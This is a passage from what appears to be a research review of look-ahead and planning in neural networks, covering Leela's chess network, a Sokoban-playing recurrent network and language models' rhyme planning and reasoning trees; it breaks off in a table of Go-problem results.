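Jenner replied that the composed problems were probably so hard that Leela often found a natural-looking first move without detecting why the move won. The filter in the original study was meant to exclude such lucky guesses. The commenter had considered a similar filter, but thought people would complain that the problems had been chosen to make networks fail.

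Evidence from more ordinary puzzles partly supports Jenner's reply. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in 2025 and since revised, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek report that T82's estimated chance of winning averages 63% in the puzzles it solves. Jenner and colleagues had also found that cutting the link in L12H12 lowers both the estimated chance of winning and the probability of the correct move. The value output therefore uses look-ahead information in puzzles like those they selected.

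The disagreement narrowed in the comments, where Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. The commenter proposed retraining Leela on help mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, reasoning that Leela should adapt quickly if it had a general look-ahead algorithm. Jenner expected it to learn faster than a new network, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition, so the test might not settle whether Leela has such an algorithm.

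### Reading out a move after every layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined which move T82 would play if its computation stopped early. They used the logit lens, which feeds activations from an intermediate layer into the network's last step. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and adapted the method to the way T82 rescales its activations. This gave them a complete set of move probabilities after every layer.

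They then played these policies against each other in a tournament:

| Policy read out after | Elo |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 points, about half of the final rating. The rise begins at layer 12, where attention head L12H12 brings information back from the third move. This timing is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the rise, but the ratings do not isolate its effect from everything else those layers do. The ratings may also understate what the earlier layers have computed, because the last step was trained to read only the output of layer 14.

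One of the paper's examples is nearly the same as the earlier puzzle, with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3 with check, a white pawn takes it, and a black rook gives checkmate on h6.

| Read out after | Most probable move | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Queen to f2 | 7% |
| Layer 4 | Queen takes on b2 | 0.4% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% |
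| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, with check | 19% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% |
| Layer 14 | Knight to g3 | 88% |

The network's preferred move changes across layers instead of steadily gaining confidence. It favours captures, then checks, and at layer 12 the rook move that gives checkmate later in the line but loses if Black plays it immediately. Iterative deepening also changes its preferred move as it searches further. But the network's early preferences look more like simple heuristics than the results of shallow searches, since several of the moves lose the queen.

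### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

In some puzzles, the readouts also showed the correct move as the most probable after an intermediate layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that T82 solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if T82 found the rest of the solution after being given the first move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of them, T82 instead chose a quiet move, one that makes no capture, check or sacrifice.

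An intermediate layer might favour the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. A probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could use for patching.

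They also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the most probable after layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in the head. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. They don't show how many of the intermediate solutions came from heuristics that happened to favour the right move.

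Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final change to a learned preference for safe play. They used an older version of Stockfish to measure how each legal move affected features such as king safety and threats, then averaged these effects, weighting each move by its probability after each layer. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

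To test whether this shift caused the failures, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to T82's activations after layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This is called steering. They chose the steering strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Steering in random directions helped much less.

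This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are often correct in puzzles, so a general push towards aggression would help with these as well as with the puzzles whose answers had been lost. A rating from full games would show whether steering makes T82 a better player or only a better puzzle solver.

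The findings make it harder to predict a network's behaviour from an algorithm found inside it. Researchers could correctly identify look-ahead in T82 and still mispredict its move, because other parts of the network also influence the choice. Likewise, a wrong move is poor evidence that the network failed to look ahead.

### What external search adds

In their appendix, Sandmann and colleagues gave the same puzzles to the full Leela program with different search budgets. With a budget of one node, the program plays the policy's most probable move. The table shows how often the program found the first move of the solution. In the last two columns, the search used move probabilities from layer 13 instead of layer 14.

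| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

A search of eight nodes recovers more than half of the forgotten puzzles, and a search of 2,048 recovers almost all of them. The last layer makes the search need more nodes on these puzzles because it lowers the probability of the correct move, and PUCT gives fewer early visits to low-probability moves. On the solved puzzles, the last layer helps, but a search of 32 nodes makes up nearly all of the difference.

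A little search is enough because T82's value network can usually recognise a winning position once it receives it as input, even when a single pass from the previous position does not lead T82 to the winning move. In the forgotten puzzles, the value network's average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% before the first move. It rises to 75.6% after the correct move, because the search has applied the move to the board and run the network again on the new position.

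Minimax would value the original position by its best move, so it would return at least about 75.6%. T82's estimate is much closer to 23.0%, the average value of all legal moves, weighted by the probability T82 gives each one. The estimate therefore does not behave like a minimax value in these positions. A network trained to predict the results of its own games could learn to produce such an average without calculating it move by move.

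Training on search results does not explain the mistakes either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that would have supplied the training target for each forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the solution. The researchers suggest that T82 instead carries over a preference for safe moves that works well in most games.

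### The five operations in Leela

| Operation | What the experiments show for T82 | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Generate candidates | Represents parts of two lines at once in some puzzles with two good moves | In selected positions |
| Predict their consequences | Represents the solver's later moves and uses them; the evidence is weak by the seventh move, and nobody has shown that it builds complete future positions | In part |
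| Evaluate the results | Uses information about what a piece could do after a future move, but nobody has found a separate value for each future position | No |
| Pass the values back | Carries information from the third move to the first, but nobody has shown that this information is a value | In part |
| Select | Gives every legal move a probability, but nobody has shown that it chooses by comparing the values of lines | In part |

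T82 therefore looks ahead in the sense used in this report, at least in some difficult tactical positions. Jenner suspected that it sometimes compares several lines too, but had only anecdotal evidence. A stronger test would find the value T82 gives to each of two lines, change one of those values without changing the represented moves, and check whether T82's preference changes.

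## What has been found inside Sokoban networks

The experiments on Leela trace a few squares and attention links in a large network. Researchers understand much more of a network with about 1.3 million weights that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have identified the activations that store its plan and many of the weights that build that plan, so the network's procedure can be compared with minimax and MCTS step by step.

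### The puzzle

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid and pushes boxes by walking into them. The goal is to get a box onto every target. The player cannot pull a box, and can push one only if the square beyond it is free. Dittadi, Bolander and Winther, in *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, name deadlocks as a major difficulty, because a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

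Here is a small level with a wall all the way around it:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | player | | |
| Row 2 | | box | | |
| Row 3 | | | wall | wall |
| Row 4 | | | | target |

The shortest solution has six moves: down, down, left, down, right, right. If the player instead pushes the box left, the box hits the outer wall. It can then only move up and down column 1, so it can never reach the target. Pushing the box up traps it in row 1 in the same way. The player can undo one push to the right, but a second push right wedges the box into a corner.

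Most of this research uses levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 grid inside the outer wall. In the standard training set, the median solution takes 30 moves. With four possible directions at every move, an exhaustive search tree of that depth would have about 10^18 leaves.

### The DRC network

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose activations form a grid that matches the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. A layer updates a square by combining the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using small sets of weights called kernels that are the same everywhere on the board.

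DRC(3,3), the most studied version, has three layers and runs them three times per move, for nine layers in sequence. Its activations carry over between moves, so by the end of a level's tenth move it has run 90 layers in sequence. Its serial computation is therefore not capped at a fixed number of layers, as it is in a single transformer pass.

DRC(3,3) learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It played levels, and training adjusted its weights to increase its reward. It had no search program and no built-in model of the rules. The network behind most of the results below gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

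Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a value iteration network, which has planning built into its layers, solved 56%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

They judged planning by behaviour alone, looking for good results in new situations, efficient learning and improvement with extra time. The last of these is the closest to search, since minimax and MCTS usually improve with time while a fixed rule gives the same answer however long it has. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a recurrent network as

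$$n_o(r^k(n_i(x)))$$

where n_i processes the input x, the block r runs k times, and n_o gives the output. Extra time increases k and leaves the weights unchanged. Guez and colleagues provided it by showing DRC networks the opening position for up to ten extra steps, during which their moves had no effect. This improved their results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network whose activations did not form a grid gained nothing.

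### Thinking time and pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC(3,3) and repeated the test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six extra "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, though it fell slightly beyond 16 steps. A later paper from the same group reports the 4.7% figure for showing the first frame ten times. Levels with long solutions benefited most. Without the extra steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early in the levels that it could solve only with them.

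The network also sometimes creates its own delay by moving the player in a circle without touching a box. This loses 0.1 points per move and leaves the puzzle unchanged. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an article on this research, describes a level where the player began by pacing this way. When the network was given thinking steps at the start, the player took a more direct route.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting in the first five moves. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks stood still more often but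 spent about the same total time on delays. A few cycles may be accidents, but most seem to give the network time to compute.

The levels where the network needed more thinking steps were not the ones where A* had to examine more positions, which counts against a close resemblance to standard search.

### Reading and changing the plan

Heuristics that improve when repeated could also benefit from thinking time, so this benefit alone does not establish planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans in the activations of a DRC(3,3) they had trained. One set of probes predicted whether the player would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square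 in one layer and had 160 weights, so it was too small to compute a plan itself. These probes did far better than probes that received the board directly.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. Several paths grew at a time, and they sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate during five forced thinking steps. During the first 50 million training steps, the network began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

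Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these plans by building levels with a short route and a longer one. They added numbers to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first square of the long route as part of the path. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of attempts to redirect the player and 56–81% of attempts to redirect a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time for the player and 4–32% for a box.

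This is close to the test that follows from Wentworth's position, because the researchers changed an intermediate goal and the network still finished the task. But the levels were handmade, and both routes led to a solution.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single pushes in difficult standard levels and succeeded 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked and excluded pushes that would obviously get a box stuck. After they stopped interfering, the network usually found a better plan than the one they had imposed.

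The two groups interpreted the plans differently. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. Their evidence for evaluation is mainly examples in which a plan changed after meeting an obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues agreed that the network had a plan, which predicted over 90% of box movements 50 moves in advance, but they found neither a value for each plan nor two plans held at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing several plans.

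### Channels that store future pushes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of the 2024 network and inspected all 96 of its channels. They found that many could be read without a probe. For example, if a channel for "right" has a high value at a square, the player will later push a box right from that square. They call channels like this path channels. Of the 59 path channels, 20 describe the movements of boxes, 10 describe the player's movements and 29 combine several directions. Most of the other 37 channels hold the next action, mark targets and other objects, or have no clear meaning.

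Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then a short-term channel stores it.

To measure how much the plan depends on these channels, the researchers erased the values that one group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

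They also changed the values in particular channels and checked whether the player's next action changed to match:

| Part of the network changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Directions found by the 2024 probe for boxes | 82.5% |
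| Directions found by the 2024 probe for the player | 20.7% |

The first two scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output. The path channels for boxes are better evidence, since they store pushes that may be many moves away. The path channels for the player affect the next action only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included both situations. This may also be why Bush and colleagues could redirect the player so reliably in levels where it had to walk to the boxes first.

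### How the network builds a path

Kernels that read the board first raise path-channel values on and around the boxes and targets. Other kernels extend these short paths one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Some continue a path in the same direction, and weaker ones pass it to a channel for another direction, so paths tend to turn only when they cannot go straight. These kernels encode part of the game's rules, for example that a push to the right moves a box one square right.

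Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The kernels that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a blocked path, weakening it until another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels by making the negative values next to shrinking paths positive. The neighbouring part of the path then survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions.

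One of those functions is competition. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within the first few moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

In simplified form, the procedure would solve the small level above like this, with each square given as (row, column):

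1. The network activates "down" and "right" at the box's square, (2, 2). It also activates "right" at (4, 3), because a push from there puts the box on the target.
2. The downward path grows from (2, 2) to (3, 2), and the rightward path grows through (2, 3) to (2, 4). From the target, the other path grows back from (4, 3) to (4, 2).
3. A box pushed down from (3, 2) lands on (4, 2), where the path back from the target begins, so the two paths connect.
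4. The rightward path from the box meets walls at (2, 4). Negative values spread back through (2, 3) to (2, 2).
5. "Down" is now stronger than "right" at (2, 2) and suppresses it.

The finished plan is "down" at (2, 2) and (3, 2), then "right" at (4, 2) and (4, 3). The channels for the player copy these pushes and add the walk from (3, 2) to (4, 1) that the player needs between the downward and rightward pushes. Paths up and left from the box would also start, but they would soon run into the outer wall.

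### Comparison with minimax and MCTS

Sokoban has no opponent, so minimax would take the highest value at every node. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an MCTS program for the game. The program uses a perfect model of the rules to generate future positions and a value network to evaluate them, then plays the move with the highest value at the root.

| Operation | Minimax or MCTS | DRC(3,3) |
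|---|---|---|
| Generate candidates | Sequences of moves | Pieces of path, growing from boxes and targets at the same time |
| Predict their consequences | Computes each complete next position | Shifts a path by one square and blocks it at obstacles; no complete future boards found |
| Evaluate the results | Gives each leaf a value | Strengthens or weakens parts of a path; no score for a whole plan found |
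| Pass the values back | Maximum values or averages, up the tree | Positive and negative values, along the path |
| Select | Compares the values of moves at the root | Strongest direction at each square suppresses the others |

For the small level, a full six-move search would list 4^6 = 4,096 sequences, including many that walk into walls. The network instead keeps one set of values per square, which different routes share. This saves a lot of memory, but the network may lose information about which pushes belong together.

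Alternative paths compete inside the Sokoban network, but they don't seem to compete on total value. Researchers have not clearly shown competition between alternatives in Leela. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths between a box and a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to fill, the network chose the longer path, because that path reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter. Since every move subtracts 0.1 points, a program that compared total rewards would have chosen the shorter path both times. The network usually finds short routes because they connect sooner.

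Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argue that path-channel values work somewhat like estimates of how good each push is, and that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The case is stronger than it was in 2024, because they have since found competing paths active at the same time. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether values that spread from the targets and ignore path length qualify. A similar question came up with an earlier maze-solving network. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but considers its range of goals too limited for the network to be very useful for studying more capable ones.

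The network's computation grows polynomially with the size of the board, whereas a search tree grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Each run of a layer does the same amount of work per square, so a run on a 40×40 board takes 16 times as much work as one on a 10×10 board. Longer paths need more runs, because a kernel moves values only one square at a time. But the network is not guaranteed to find a solution. Since Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, a procedure that uses so little computation almost certainly fails on some levels, however long it runs.

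The network also fails on some easy levels. Its output stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe to test larger levels. On simple zigzag corridors, the network solved every size up to 15×15 and none larger, even with extra thinking time. The values in the path channels fade as a path grows, and on a 40×40 board they disappeared after 10 to 15 squares.

Multiplying the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 level it had previously failed to solve. The main text of the 2025 paper gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 was enough, and with 1.4 a path on a level of that size got stuck in a loop. Either way, a change based on an account of the weights had the predicted effect, which is good evidence for that account.

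External search still solves more hard levels, given enough time. Guez and colleagues tested a nine-layer DRC, run once per move, that solved 80% of hard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours.

### How far the evidence extends

The DRC design suits Sokoban unusually well because its activations form a grid like the board, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box from one square to the next. A transformer or another type of network might learn something quite different, and in a task without a map, a network has no obvious place to represent a path.

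The result seems stable within this design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and similar extension kernels in all of them. Most also showed the same competition between directions. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network trained on Sokoban and in a DRC trained on a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

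The account of the original network is also incomplete. Researchers could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. They cannot explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes makes it choose a worse plan. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from moving several boxes in an order that keeps them out of each other's way. The known mechanisms explain much more about how the network finds a route for one box than about how it chooses that order.

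## Planning and search in language models

A Sokoban network can store its plan on a grid that matches the board. A language model has no such grid, but it could plan in the activations of each forward pass or in the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning within the activations because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first method improvisation and the second planning.

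In 2025, Anthropic reported evidence of planning in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a separate network to break the model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

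When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, because "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". The researchers also inserted words that the first line gave no reason to expect, such as "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

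This is look-ahead, because the model represented a future word and used it to choose earlier ones. But *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence comes from a few examples in one proprietary model, so other researchers cannot reproduce it. Later studies have therefore used open models.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding a future word in a model's activations is not enough to show planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no plan. They define latent planning as having an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

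- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because the model could predict "is" without representing the capital.

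Hanna and Ameisen's main test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They studied five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. All five got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the other two fell in between.

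In a similar test, the models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but did not use it to choose the verb, so they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-weight model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely, partly through other features that promote "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such planning features, the models became less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying the features' activity by five greatly improved results on the "an" examples the models had got wrong, while boosting random features did not help. The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, so they seem to contain an early form of the same mechanism. Neither switching off nor boosting the planning features had much effect on "a",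 which the models choose by default.

A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing the article would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar features. Still, both tests require the model to plan only one word ahead.

### Rhyming in open models

A couplet requires planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen asked the Qwen-3 models to complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its features suggested that it mostly improvised. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. The model then attended back to the end of the first line and copied its rhyme sound.

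The test for planning was to suppress the sound features at the end of the first line and insert those of a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. With the new sound still inserted, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original wording as after the changed wording.

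The model did plan a short way ahead in a few couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that both kinds of planning improve with model size, with forward planning improving first, but that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in models with 14 billion weights. They suggest that ordinary training creates little pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning might create more pressure, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

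Maar and colleagues were more positive, concluding from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights that implicit planning is universal and begins at 1 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, then added this difference at the end of a first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

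Hanna and Ameisen partly disagree with Maar and colleagues about what counts as backward planning. Both groups found that changing the intended rhyme changes earlier words, but Hanna and Ameisen also require the new words to suit the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues instead removed the first line and the final word of a couplet and had the model fill in the final word. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. But a model that wrote the line without planning its rhyme would also pass this test, because it would have chosen a rhyme that fitted the words before it.

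Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families store the coming rhyme. In all three families, probes reading the activations at the line break predicted the rhyme better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a line that ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright".

Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, often changed its rhyme. Replacing the activations in its most sensitive layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The other models, including a Llama with 70 billion weights, took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the difference between Gemma and the other models was large. Size alone therefore does not determine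 whether a model stores the rhyme at the line break. Probes alone would have suggested planning at the line break in several models that did not use the information found there.

### A planned word and a tree

Even the "rabbit" example lacks many of the steps in minimax and MCTS. A program that searched for a good second line could list endings such as "rabbit" and "habit". It would then write several lines leading to each ending, score the lines for sense and rhythm, give each ending the score of its best line, and choose the highest-scoring ending.

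Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible endings for the line, and the one it selected shaped the line. This amounts to generating candidates and selecting one, but the experiments did not show that the model composed a line for each ending, scored the lines or compared the scores. It may have selected "rabbit" simply because the word rhymes with "grab it" and is strongly associated with carrots.

Writing towards a chosen ending is more like the reasoning of the chess player who worked back from the square f3. The ending rules out many words without the model having to examine complete lines. Writing this way also takes far fewer sequential steps than the long paths that language models failed to find in a single forward pass.

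### Search trees in reasoning text

Models trained on written minimax trees can reproduce them, but most language models write their reasoning as ordinary prose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) turned such prose into search trees in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer than chess in training data, so the models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

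In the tournament, each of the 27 models played four games against every other model, for a total of 1,404 games. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 provided only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues analysed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. This gave them 9,696 traces, one for each turn.

GPT-5 read each trace and built a tree of the moves the player had considered. The first level contains the player's candidate moves, the second contains the opponent's replies, and so on. To check the extraction, a person built trees by hand from 140 traces. The two versions matched exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the remaining differences were small.

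The trees were shallow, with the average depth of the longest line ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models and a mean of 1.78. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game. The comparison is rough because the earlier researchers inferred human depths from players' moves, while Chen and colleagues took the models' depths from their written reasoning.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher of two reasoning effort levels. Across models, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, but tree depth did not once Chen and colleagues controlled for this number. The analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth because it included so few models and depth tended to rise with breadth.

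### One tree scored two ways

Chen and colleagues also tested how the models chose a move from their trees. They fitted an evaluation function to each model's choices. The function scores a position by how central the pieces are and how many unblocked patterns of two, three or four each side has. They then compared rules for using the function. The full-tree rule uses minimax to pass the values of the leaves up to the candidate moves, while the "myopic" rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move.

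Here is one of their illustrative trees with invented values, all from the point of view of the player choosing the move. The player considers the squares (2, 4) and (0, 3), and looks at two replies to the first:

| Candidate | Value right after the move | Values after the replies | Myopic score | Full-tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 6 | 5 or −4 | 6 | −4 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | No replies considered | 3 | 3 |

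The myopic rule chooses (2, 4), but the full-tree rule chooses (0, 3) because the opponent can answer (2, 4) with the reply worth −4. A model that wrote this tree and still played (2, 4) would have generated that reply without using it to choose its move.

The myopic rule fitted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. In the earlier research, the tree-search model predicted people's moves better than the myopic model did.

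A third rule combined the two. When the opponent is to move, it values a position s as

$$V(s) = (1 - \gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min V(s')$$

where h is the evaluation function, s′ stands for the positions after the replies, and γ is the weight given to deeper positions. In the example, (2, 4) scores 6 − 10γ, so it falls below (0, 3) once γ exceeds 0.3. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general evaluation function and got zero for 10 of the 13 models, but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. A few models may therefore make some use of deeper positions.

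Myopic players can still detect threats without simulating the opponent's winning reply. Their evaluation function counts the opponent's unblocked threes, so they can reject a move that leaves one on the board. The models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats also won more often.

### Cutting paragraphs from the reasoning

A rule can fit a model's moves without describing how the model chose them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. They removed selected paragraphs, always including those that stated the final decision, and had each model choose a move again from the remaining text without further reasoning.

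| What else they removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0–2.1% |
| The largest branch for a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| The whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The chosen branch, except paragraphs that simulated only the player's first move | 2.5–4.5% |
| The chosen branch, except paragraphs that simulated only the first move or only the opponent's reply | 2.1–3.7% |

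The models clearly used what they had written, unlike the maze-solving transformers, which did equally well when trained on traces from the wrong mazes. But restoring the paragraphs about the first move recovered nearly all of the original choices, and restoring the paragraphs about replies added little.

This does not fully establish that the deeper analysis was useless. A model may work through several replies to a move, then write a paragraph that says the move looks strong and mentions only that move. Restoring that paragraph would also restore the result of the deeper analysis. The experiment shows that the models did not need to reread the deeper lines, but not that those lines never affected their verdicts. The good fit of the myopic rule is separate evidence that the deeper lines had little effect.

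Chen and colleagues suggest that attention may be poor at passing values back through a long text. Another possibility is that ignoring deep lines is sensible, because the model's predictions about future positions become less reliable with each ply.

The results cover one game and mostly models from 2025, and they exclude the leading proprietary models because the method requires readable reasoning traces. The trees contain only moves that a model named in its reasoning, so the method would miss any other moves the model considered within a forward pass.

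### Newer models on Go problems

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave newer language models a harder test, 600 Go problems in which the player has to find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. It compared the models with plain MCTS and with KataGo, a Go program that combines MCTS with a neural network. Both programs had a budget of 200 playouts or visits per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct first moves when the problem came without a list of options.

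| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
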